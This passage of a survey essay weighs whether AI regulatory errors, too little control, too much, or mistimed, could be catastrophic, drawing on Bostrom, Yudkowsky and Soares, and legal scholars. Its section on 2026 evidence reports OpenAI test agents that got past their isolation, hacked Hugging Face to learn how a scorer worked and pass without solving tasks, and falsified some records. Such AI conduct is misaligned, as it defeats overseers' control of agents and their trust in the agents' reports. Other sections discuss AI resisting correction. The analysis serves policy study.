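# Whether regulatory error in AI governance could pose catastrophic risks

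## What a regulatory error is, and what would make one catastrophic

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, licences and international agreements through which governments try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments make mistakes in this, as they do in regulating drugs or banks, and those mistakes usually waste money, delay useful products, or allow injuries that better rules would have prevented. Some researchers argue that a mistake in governing AI could do far more harm, by killing millions of people, causing human extinction, or keeping humanity from most of the good it might otherwise have achieved.

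People disagree about which regulatory error would be catastrophic, since a missing rule and a bad rule can both do harm. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes an American debate in which both sides cite precedents. Opponents of regulation credit the light rules of the 1990s for the modern internet, while supporters blame two decades of lightly regulated social media for damage to mental health and democracy. The dispute over AI centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and on the superintelligence that may follow them, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all fields.

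### Kinds of error

A regulatory error is a rule, or the absence of one, that leaves society worse off than an available alternative would have. Carvão and colleagues use a narrower notion, regulatory failure, for intervention that misses its stated objectives or does net social harm. This definition excludes two cases that are important for AI. A government that passes no law has not intervened, but it can still be making a serious error. A law can also do net good even though an available alternative would have prevented a disaster.

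Over-control means restricting AI that would have done more good than harm. Suppose a health regulator blocks an AI system for reading mammograms for five years, and the system would have found tumours that radiologists missed. Under-control means allowing AI that does more harm than good. Suppose a government lets a company release a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and somebody uses it to make one. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) describes both errors in statistical terms. If the regulator's starting hypothesis is that a new technology is harmless, wrongly blocking it is a type I error (a false alarm), and wrongly allowing it is a type II error (a miss).

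Even a competent regulator will make both kinds of error. Before release, officials have only test results, early incidents and expert opinion to go on, and on that evidence some harmless systems look alarming and some dangerous ones look safe. If officials lower the bar for intervention, they catch more dangerous systems but also block more harmless ones. Only better measurement reduces both errors together. Where to set the bar depends on the consequences of each error, which a regulator can list for a system that reads mammograms. Kaivanto argues that nobody can do so credibly for foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many different tasks, because their uses are open-ended. A decision about a frontier model can therefore be reasonable on the evidence and still turn out to be an error.

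Another kind of error is misdirected control, in which rules impose costs but leave the serious danger untouched or make it worse. For example, a law might require every chatbot to carry a warning label and every developer to file a two-hundred-page report, while nobody tests whether the model can break into a power grid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calls this "safety theater" in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and worries that box-ticking would crowd out real work on the risks. Firms can also respond to strict rules by moving elsewhere or, as Carvão and colleagues note, by designing around them in ways that keep the risk and make it harder to see.

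A rule with the right content can also come at the wrong time. The standard statement of this problem is the Collingridge dilemma, from 1980, which Carvão and colleagues apply to AI. Early in a technology's life, a government can still change its course but does not know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and firms depend on the technology and change is expensive. A detailed law that comes too early locks in its drafters' first guesses. Bostrom suggests that if a pause (a halt, intended to be temporary, in developing or deploying more capable AI) came too early, people would conclude it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. If a government acts too late, the harm has already happened. In its summary of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for policymakers, the law firm Wiggin calls the same problem the "evidence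 dilemma", because capabilities advance quickly while evidence about risks and remedies emerges slowly.

### Costly, catastrophic, existential

Most of these errors do harm but are not catastrophic. An error is catastrophic if it causes harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could still recover.

The threshold for calling an outcome catastrophic can greatly change estimates of the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. The study asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, including governance failure. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. On that definition, the experts gave every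 risk at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date, but they used a much higher threshold, 800 million deaths in one case.

The financial threshold is loose. A hundred billion dollars is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so an over-strict rule that held growth back by that much would qualify as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Their scale also puts authoritarian lock-in at the same level as a million deaths, though they say it might belong nearer to a hundred million. Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a ban, that nobody can undo any longer. The death count is the more useful half of the definition for comparing regulatory errors.

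The same study contains rough expert guesses at how much inaction would raise the risk of catastrophe. On average, the panel put the probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% if organisations and governments carried on as before, and at 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. For competitive dynamics (races between developers or between states), the figures were 16.6% and about 7%. These are beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and each expert could have had different policies in mind for "pragmatic". The panel rated only those two scenarios, neither of which involved heavy or badly made rules, so the study has no comparable figure for over-control.

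Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A regulatory error could qualify under the second half of that definition. A catastrophe can kill many people without being existential. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover from either.

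Nick Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four groups. In a bang, intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a crunch, human life goes on, but something permanently blocks its development to a "posthuman" stage with capacities far beyond today's. In a shriek, humanity reaches that stage but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, it drifts slowly and irrevocably away from the things people value.

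This list included errors of control from the start. One of the crunches is headed "Misguided world government or another static social equilibrium stops technological progress". Bostrom's example is a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and then uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt. One of the shrieks is a repressive global regime, perhaps acting on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, that decides to allow only a small part of the good a posthuman world could contain. He added that a small group might set up such a regime if it controlled the first superintelligence, so this shriek could result from too little control over AI as well as too much. A clearer example of too little control is one of the bangs, in which a badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone.

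He judged the probability of a crunch "much smaller" than that of a bang and advised against letting crunches dominate anyone's thinking, though he said that a substantial slowdown in technological and economic development would be a reason to reconsider them. He gave shrieks as a group a "substantial" probability, but that group also includes flawed superintelligence, so the estimate is not specific to repressive governments. None of these estimates rests on a calculation, and neither scenario looks much like an ordinary AI law. The 2002 list does establish the conceptual point that a deliberate and permanent stop to technology can count as an existential disaster even if nobody dies of it.

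Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the idea but renamed it "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never comes close to the technological capabilities it could have attained. One way this could happen is that a stable global regime blocks further technological change. He thought the fast pace of modern change made this kind of plateau look less imminent.

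### When an error of control would be existential

Most regulatory errors would contribute to a disaster indirectly. A missing law, for example, could make it more likely that people are killed by a virus or by an AI system that escapes its operators. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI is different because the ban itself would be the disaster, if it is one at all. The term for the indirect role is "existential risk factor", which the EA Forum entry *existential risk factor*, based on a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe.

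The philosopher Hilary Greaves offers a more exact boundary in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). On one of the definitions she favours, an event is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, which is the average value of all the ways things could go, weighted by their probabilities. She suggests reading "large" as 90%, and says 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose that extinction would leave nothing of value and that a careless rule raises its probability from 10% to 20%. Expected value then falls from 90% to 80% of what a safe future would hold, a loss of one ninth. That would be an appalling mistake, but it would be a risk factor rather than an existential catastrophe itself. Even at 50%, a permanent ban would qualify only if more than half of the future's expected value depended on the forbidden technology, and people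 who disagree about bans often disagree about whether it does.

Not every distant cause of a catastrophe should be blamed for it. Greaves imagines someone helping a stranger across the road, which changes who is later born through a string of accidents and leads to a totalitarian takeover a century on. It would be strange to call the kindness a catastrophe. One remedy she considers is to require that the link between the act and the outcome be predictable, or robust to small changes in circumstances. The same test makes sense for regulation. Under it, a licensing rule that predictably drives dangerous research into secret military laboratories could count as a catastrophic error, but a tax form that happens to delay the one scientist who would have solved a safety problem would not.

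For a regulatory error to end in an existential loss, then, three things have to be true of it.

A regulatory error is catastrophic only if it affects humanity as a whole. A ban in one country doesn't do that as long as other countries keep developing the technology, but lax regulation in one country might, because a virus or a runaway AI system can cross borders.

The loss also has to be permanent, as extinction is. By most accounts, a forty-year halt would not be permanent if development resumed afterwards. But Bostrom noted in 2002 that a delay outlasting nearly everyone now alive would itself be an existential loss if much of what makes a future desirable is that these people get to share in it. He left open whether to accept that condition.

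Finally, the error has to go uncorrected until it is too late. This condition differs from permanence because a rule can be easy to change even when the damage is permanent. If a rule is missing, legislators can correct the error only until the disaster strikes, even if the law would have been easy to pass a week earlier. They can lift a ban in any year, so a ban becomes existential only if they never lift it, or if another disaster that the forbidden technology would have averted happens first.

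The design of a halt affects how likely correction is. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord distinguished a pause, after which development resumes automatically, from a moratorium, which stays in force until society decides there is a compelling case for reversing it. He prefers the moratorium. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the United States and China agree on a verified deal that holds superintelligence back until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox say the plan keeps the whole process reversible. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, since development could not continue anywhere.

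Nobody can confirm in advance that an outcome will be permanent. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that AI has made impossible to overthrow. Only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else still reasonably hopes it will fall. Calling a law or a ban an existential error, or denying that it is one, is therefore always a claim about probability.

Writers disagree about which error, if any, could meet all three conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that too little control is the fatal error and call for a global ban on advanced AI. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that political leaders have a duty to heed scientists who warn of extinction. Bostrom is among those who fear the opposite mistake, a halt that lasts too long or becomes permanent. Other writers care less about the amount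 of control than about its quality, and expect badly made rules to increase the danger they were meant to reduce. Some fear that the institutions created to enforce the rules could outlive their purpose and become a lasting tyranny. Still others see regulatory error as an ordinary problem, sometimes a very damaging one, that societies notice and repair, and not as an existential risk.

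## The view that too little control is the catastrophic error

People who hold this view expect the worst outcome to come from an AI system that governments could have stopped and didn't. They argue that a developer takes too little care because it would suffer only a small part of the harm from a global disaster, and that any developer that takes more care falls behind its competitors. A disaster with very capable AI might also leave nobody able to try again, so they conclude that a government that waits for proof of the danger will act too late.

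This reasoning can support anything from compulsory safety tests to a worldwide ban. The measure a person favours depends mostly on how likely they think the disaster is.

### Why developers would take too much risk

Noam Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, makes the economic part of the case with the example of an AI tool that writes software. If the tool produces code with security holes, some of the harm falls on the programmers who use it, but most falls on people who use the finished software and never used the tool. Those people will struggle to trace a loss back to the tool's developer, and the programmer who failed to check the code may be liable instead. Each loss may also be too small to justify a lawsuit, even when the total is enormous. Economists call a cost that a producer pushes onto outsiders an externality, and carbon emissions are a familiar example.

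A further problem is that no company or insurer could pay for a very large disaster. In a hypothetical example, a precaution costs $5 billion and lowers the probability of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. It saves society $100 billion on average, so it is worth taking. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves its shareholders only $1 billion on average, and they are better off without it.

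Firms have their own reasons to be careful, but these don't make them count everyone else's losses in full. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI grant that a catastrophic failure would damage a developer's reputation and invite a regulatory backlash. The people who run these companies would also die in a human extinction, but that fear deters an executive much less if they expect a rival to build the same system anyway.

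Kolt thinks competition makes the problem worse. A firm that spends more on safety, or holds back an impressive model, falls behind firms that don't, so the most reckless developers could end up leading the field. He accepts that competition also brings useful products to people sooner. Recent events at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fit his account. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down in September 2026, while outside reviewers were finding that Anthropic itself had sped up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it. Anthropic may have sped up because no firm can slow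 down alone without falling behind, or it may simply have wanted to stay ahead.

### No second attempt

Many safety rules grew out of accidents. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause, regulators change the rules and airlines go on flying. This works because a crash kills only a tiny share of the population, and everyone else can learn from it.

Some AI disasters might be impossible to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies. If the model turns out to help people make a dangerous virus, a new law can cover later models but can't undo the release. Loss of control could be worse. In that case, an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off.

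Yudkowsky and Soares base their book on this second danger. They point out that developers do not write an AI system's goals line by line. Training rewards behaviour, and the goals it produces may not be the ones anyone wanted. Engineers who notice unwanted goals in a weak system can retrain it, but a superintelligence could prevent them from doing so. Engineers therefore need methods that work on the first system powerful enough to defeat humanity, although they can only have tested those methods on weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an attempt with present techniques would fail and everyone would die.

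The argument is most open to challenge on the jump from weaker systems to one that could overpower humanity. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, failures that kill hundreds or thousands of people should come first, and governments could tighten the rules after each one. As a reason to doubt that progress will be so smooth, Kolt cites a model that went from failing logic and mathematics problems to near-perfect accuracy after longer training. That improvement is still far from a sudden ability to overpower humanity.

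Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that lessons from AI systems that can't resist correction will fail to carry over to systems that can. It doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. Nobody can safely test the claim on systems that can resist correction. People who believe the claim see this as a reason for caution, but a sceptic can fairly say that it makes the claim hard to refute.

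### From readiness to a global ban

Since Yudkowsky and Soares think one failure anywhere would kill everyone, they want a ban that applies everywhere. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for their book, they accept that some governments might try to build superintelligence anyway, so they call for monitoring and strict enforcement. They cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents. In a 2023 article, Yudkowsky had argued that states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium he proposed. The online material also includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to illustrate what an agreement might contain, and acknowledges that the drafters are not experts in international law.

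The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, published a longer proposal in November 2025 and condensed it in its *Summary*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, track AI chips to check compliance, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI applications. The drafters think this would work if governments adopted it now, but they concede that the political will is missing and that better training methods could undermine the plan.

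*Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, argues for acting soon because, within a few years, building superintelligence might take so few resources that nobody could monitor it and even terrorist groups might manage it. If so, governments cannot wait for clearer evidence before imposing a ban. The same trend would also weaken a ban already in force, which helps explain why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips.

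Someone who shares the worry but puts the probability of disaster at 5% has much less reason to want a ban, especially if delay would also do grave harm. Most of the moderate proposals try to prepare governments for a danger that they can't yet measure. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors warn that humanity could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. They propose rules that tighten automatically when models reach specified levels of capability, and they want developers to have to show that their systems are safe. Automatic rules would let legislators settle the response in advance instead of arguing about it during an emergency.

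Kolt recommends a varied portfolio of regulatory strategies, so that one mistaken assumption doesn't defeat them all, and a form of cost-benefit analysis that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Winter and Bullock want governments to build up their institutional capacity aggressively now, while the risks are still uncertain (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*). In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib is sceptical of AI regulation in general but makes an exception for targeted laws on catastrophic risk. He is puzzled by writers who agree with him about the danger but oppose the actual bills.

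### A duty under international law

Some lawyers go further and argue that governments are already breaking the law by doing so little. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, start from the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. The principle developed mainly in environmental law, but they argue that it has become a general principle of international law and now covers any threat to humanity's existence, even one that scientists cannot confirm. They combine it with the right to life, which they read as obliging states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. States would then have a positive duty to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They find that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention on AI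 addresses that risk directly.

The argument depends on the legal status of the precautionary principle, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. A court that accepted the duty would also have to decide what satisfies it. A ban would reduce the risk of extinction, but so might inspections, and the right to life gives a judge little basis for choosing between them. Patients whom a more capable AI might have saved could appeal to the same right. The argument is strongest against a government that has considered the danger and done nothing.

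### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and some of their tasks turned out to be impossible.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how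 the automated scorer worked so that they could pass without solving the task. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignments. Some also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts the team checked contained small falsifications.

The incident supports the view that a leading developer can lose control of its own systems. It also happened during internal testing, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it. It is much weaker evidence that a missing law was to blame. Hacking was a crime long before July, and California is now suing OpenAI over its safeguards. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, although LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty unclear. The findings also do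 not identify a rule that would have prevented the attack. This failure did allow a second attempt, since people could study it afterwards and change their practices.

A clearer gap is that the investigation itself depended on OpenAI's invitation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI requested the outside analysis and limited the period it covered. That period excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they write that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators again affected some of their editorial decisions. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR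 urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious. A law could require this, even of companies that would not invite investigators themselves.

For METR's other major study of the year, its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and that it attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research.

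The central estimate, based on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, is that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

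Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in this study, explains why a doubling worries her in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In her model, an AI system's capability is the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and total growth doubles while computing power grows at the same rate as before, then efficiency must be improving three times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times.

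Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the work must speed up by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If faster research keeps producing AI that speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Each step adds an assumption, so the result is much less certain than METR's measurement. Her tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees reported in informal polls, but METR regards those polls as very weak evidence.

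The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same study as a sign that time is running out, and lists stopping the laboratories among the options. If the estimated pace holds, a law that takes two years to pass will arrive after what used to be four years of progress.

The index does not establish that the faster models are dangerous. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would halt the acceleration within a year, but had little confidence in that finding.

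Outsiders cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That may well be right, but legislators still have to rely on METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

Anthropic set a threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy, and it also decides when the threshold has been met. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

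### How much evidence a regulator needs

Opponents of early regulation argue that it gives up the certain benefits of AI to avoid catastrophic harms that are speculative. The legal scholar John McGinnis takes this position, as do Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* recommends rules for specific uses of AI and ways to redress harm when it occurs. The policy analyst Dean Ball told Wiblin that governments should wait for a problem to take shape before regulating, because early rules set a course that is hard to change.

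The contrast between certain benefits and speculative harms applies well to systems people already use, but less well to superintelligence, because its benefits are as speculative as its dangers. Relying on compensation after harm occurs also assumes that someone survives to receive it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on extinction from AI, since nothing comparable has ever happened. They also argue that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answers that the lack of a precise probability doesn't make the probability low. Governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact figures. He adds that the principle about reasonable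 disagreement would invalidate a large share of existing law.

He thinks forecasters can make rough estimates by dividing the problem into parts. They can ask how likely it is that someone builds AI with superhuman general abilities, how likely such a system is to have the wrong goals, and how likely humanity would then be to die out. They can draw on past progress in AI, known cases of AI systems that pursued the wrong goal, and the species that humans have driven to extinction. Suppose the three answers are 50%, 40% and 25%. Multiplying them gives 5%. If each answer is half as large, the result falls to about 0.6%, so modest disagreements about each part can produce a large disagreement about the overall risk. Even the lower figure is alarming for a risk of extinction, but the method can't show that either set of answers is right, and the fate of other species is only a loose guide to humanity's.

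Tokson also relies on a claim that most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent, which overstates the agreement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% gave such an answer, depending on the wording of the question. Druzin and colleagues, who share Tokson's conclusion, say that there is no scientific consensus on the probability. Tokson infers from this kind of uncertainty that governments should choose the policy with the best worst case, but that decision rule has serious problems when regulation might also end badly.

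In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell question whether regulators should demand proof before acting. They value evidence but argue that it accumulates unevenly, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers can study familiar, measurable harms more easily than unprecedented ones. A regulator that insists on the same high standard of proof for every danger will therefore systematically neglect some dangers. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a reason to examine such calls carefully, but it doesn't show that the people who make them about AI are insincere or wrong.

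They propose regulating first to gather information, through measures such as registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Someone who doubts the danger could accept much of this, because such rules are far less burdensome than a ban and the information they produce might show that the fears were exaggerated. Ball, for example, opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on frontier developers, but supports its successor, SB 53. Yudkowsky and Soares have less reason to be satisfied, because better information helps only if clear warnings arrive while governments can still act, and neither of them thinks anyone can count on that.

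## The view that delay or a permanent halt is the catastrophic error

People go on dying while governments wait for better evidence. Bostrom estimates that disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a government that needlessly delayed it by a single year would have made a catastrophic error, even though the victims would seem to have died of ordinary causes.

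A permanent halt would be worse than a delay, since humanity would also lose whatever else the technology could have given it. People often fear both, but the two fears rest on different moral premises. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has good reason to object to a ten-year delay, while someone who cares equally about every future generation can accept that delay but not a permanent ban.

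Some people also think governments are prone to this mistake. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the EA Forum, Barnett says he can hardly name a technology that society clearly regulates too little. He therefore expects campaigns for more AI regulation to push it past the best level.

### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but has only months to live without the operation. She could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she might die first. People who want a halt sometimes compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead, which anyone can survive by declining to play. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is more like the patient. He reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, arguing that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, because ageing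 will kill them within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

The analogy fits individuals better than it fits humanity, which continues through new births as its members die. Bostrom therefore adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He defers the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, to later work.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he takes 40 years as the average time people have left. He then supposes that superintelligence would bring treatments that keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability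 that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, he told a reader that it would be highly misleading to read 97% as an acceptable level of risk, because the calculation leaves out how the gains are shared and whether people value a distant decade as much as the next ten years. He also said that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. It would fall much further if only the very rich could get the treatments, since average life expectancy would then barely change.

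Another reader pointed out that the calculation treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain. Hardly anyone would let 97% of humanity die so that the rest could live for centuries. The gamble seems even worse to anyone who cares about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that it would leave people with radically unequal lives. Both points are fair, but they rely on moral considerations that a sum of life-years leaves out.

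### How long to wait

Governments could also delay a launch while researchers make it safer. Bostrom therefore calculates the delay that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy. In years, it is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. With the life expectancies above, m₀ is 1/40 (2.5%) and m₁ is 1/1,400 (about 0.07%). Safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, and the equivalent continuous rate is r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the value inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

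The table gives the results when a launch today would carry a 50% risk.

| Risk removed each year (g) | r | Value in brackets | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.72 | none | 50% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 2.68 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 14.8 | 3.9 years | 3% |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research saves more people than die because of the delay. At 1% progress, a year of research lowers the risk of universal death by only half a percentage point. In that year 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. At 50% progress, each year is very valuable at first, but little risk remains after four years. The delay is longest at 10%, where research is fast enough to justify waiting but still takes a long time.

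The model overestimates the harm of a short delay. Its constant annual death rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years, but most people die late in life, so fewer would die during a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. Using 0.8% changes the formula's result from a 9.4-year delay to one of about 20 years. The best delay would lie between the two, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

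The results also depend on how people value their later years. If they care 3% less about each successive year, the delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years at 10% progress, and from zero to 29 years at 1% progress. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, those delays fall to 6.7 years and zero. Adding a typical degree of reluctance to gamble with one's lifespan brings them to 8.4 and 4.4 years. Bostrom concludes that such changes leave the basic pattern intact. That is reasonable when safety research makes decent progress, but when progress is slow, the delay ranges from zero to 29 years.

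### Whether only existing people count

Most of the criticism concerns the moral premise. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected on LessWrong that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting life-years captures neither wish. Bostrom considers concern for relatives and thinks it may roughly cancel out, because young people also want their parents to live. But he includes only relatives who are already alive, and leaves the wish that humanity survive for a separate analysis.

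Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have risked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he considers the person-affecting view a possible component of a sound moral view, not the whole truth. He added that it describes what governments do better than a view that counts all possible future people equally. Habryka replied that there are many positions between those two, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if the people already alive stayed happy.

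A modest concern for later generations changes the results a great deal. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those who come after them. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%. These people could still expect to live about 1,000 more years on average, but at the model's death rate, almost a quarter of them would die before the launch.

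Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. A vote would make the decision more legitimate, but the majority would be deciding for people with different interests. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people lose less by waiting. He thinks the best launch date is probably earlier if the worst off are given extra weight, as they are in some ethical theories.

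Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a pause could backfire in many ways. Häggström and Kulveit both expect this disclaimer to have little effect, and describe the paper as an opportunity for motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone spreads a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. They may be right about how people will use the paper, but the disclaimer is accurate. Bostrom's formula leaves out governments, rivals and enforcement, and a law meant to achieve the best date could easily produce a worse one.

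### Building quickly and pausing late

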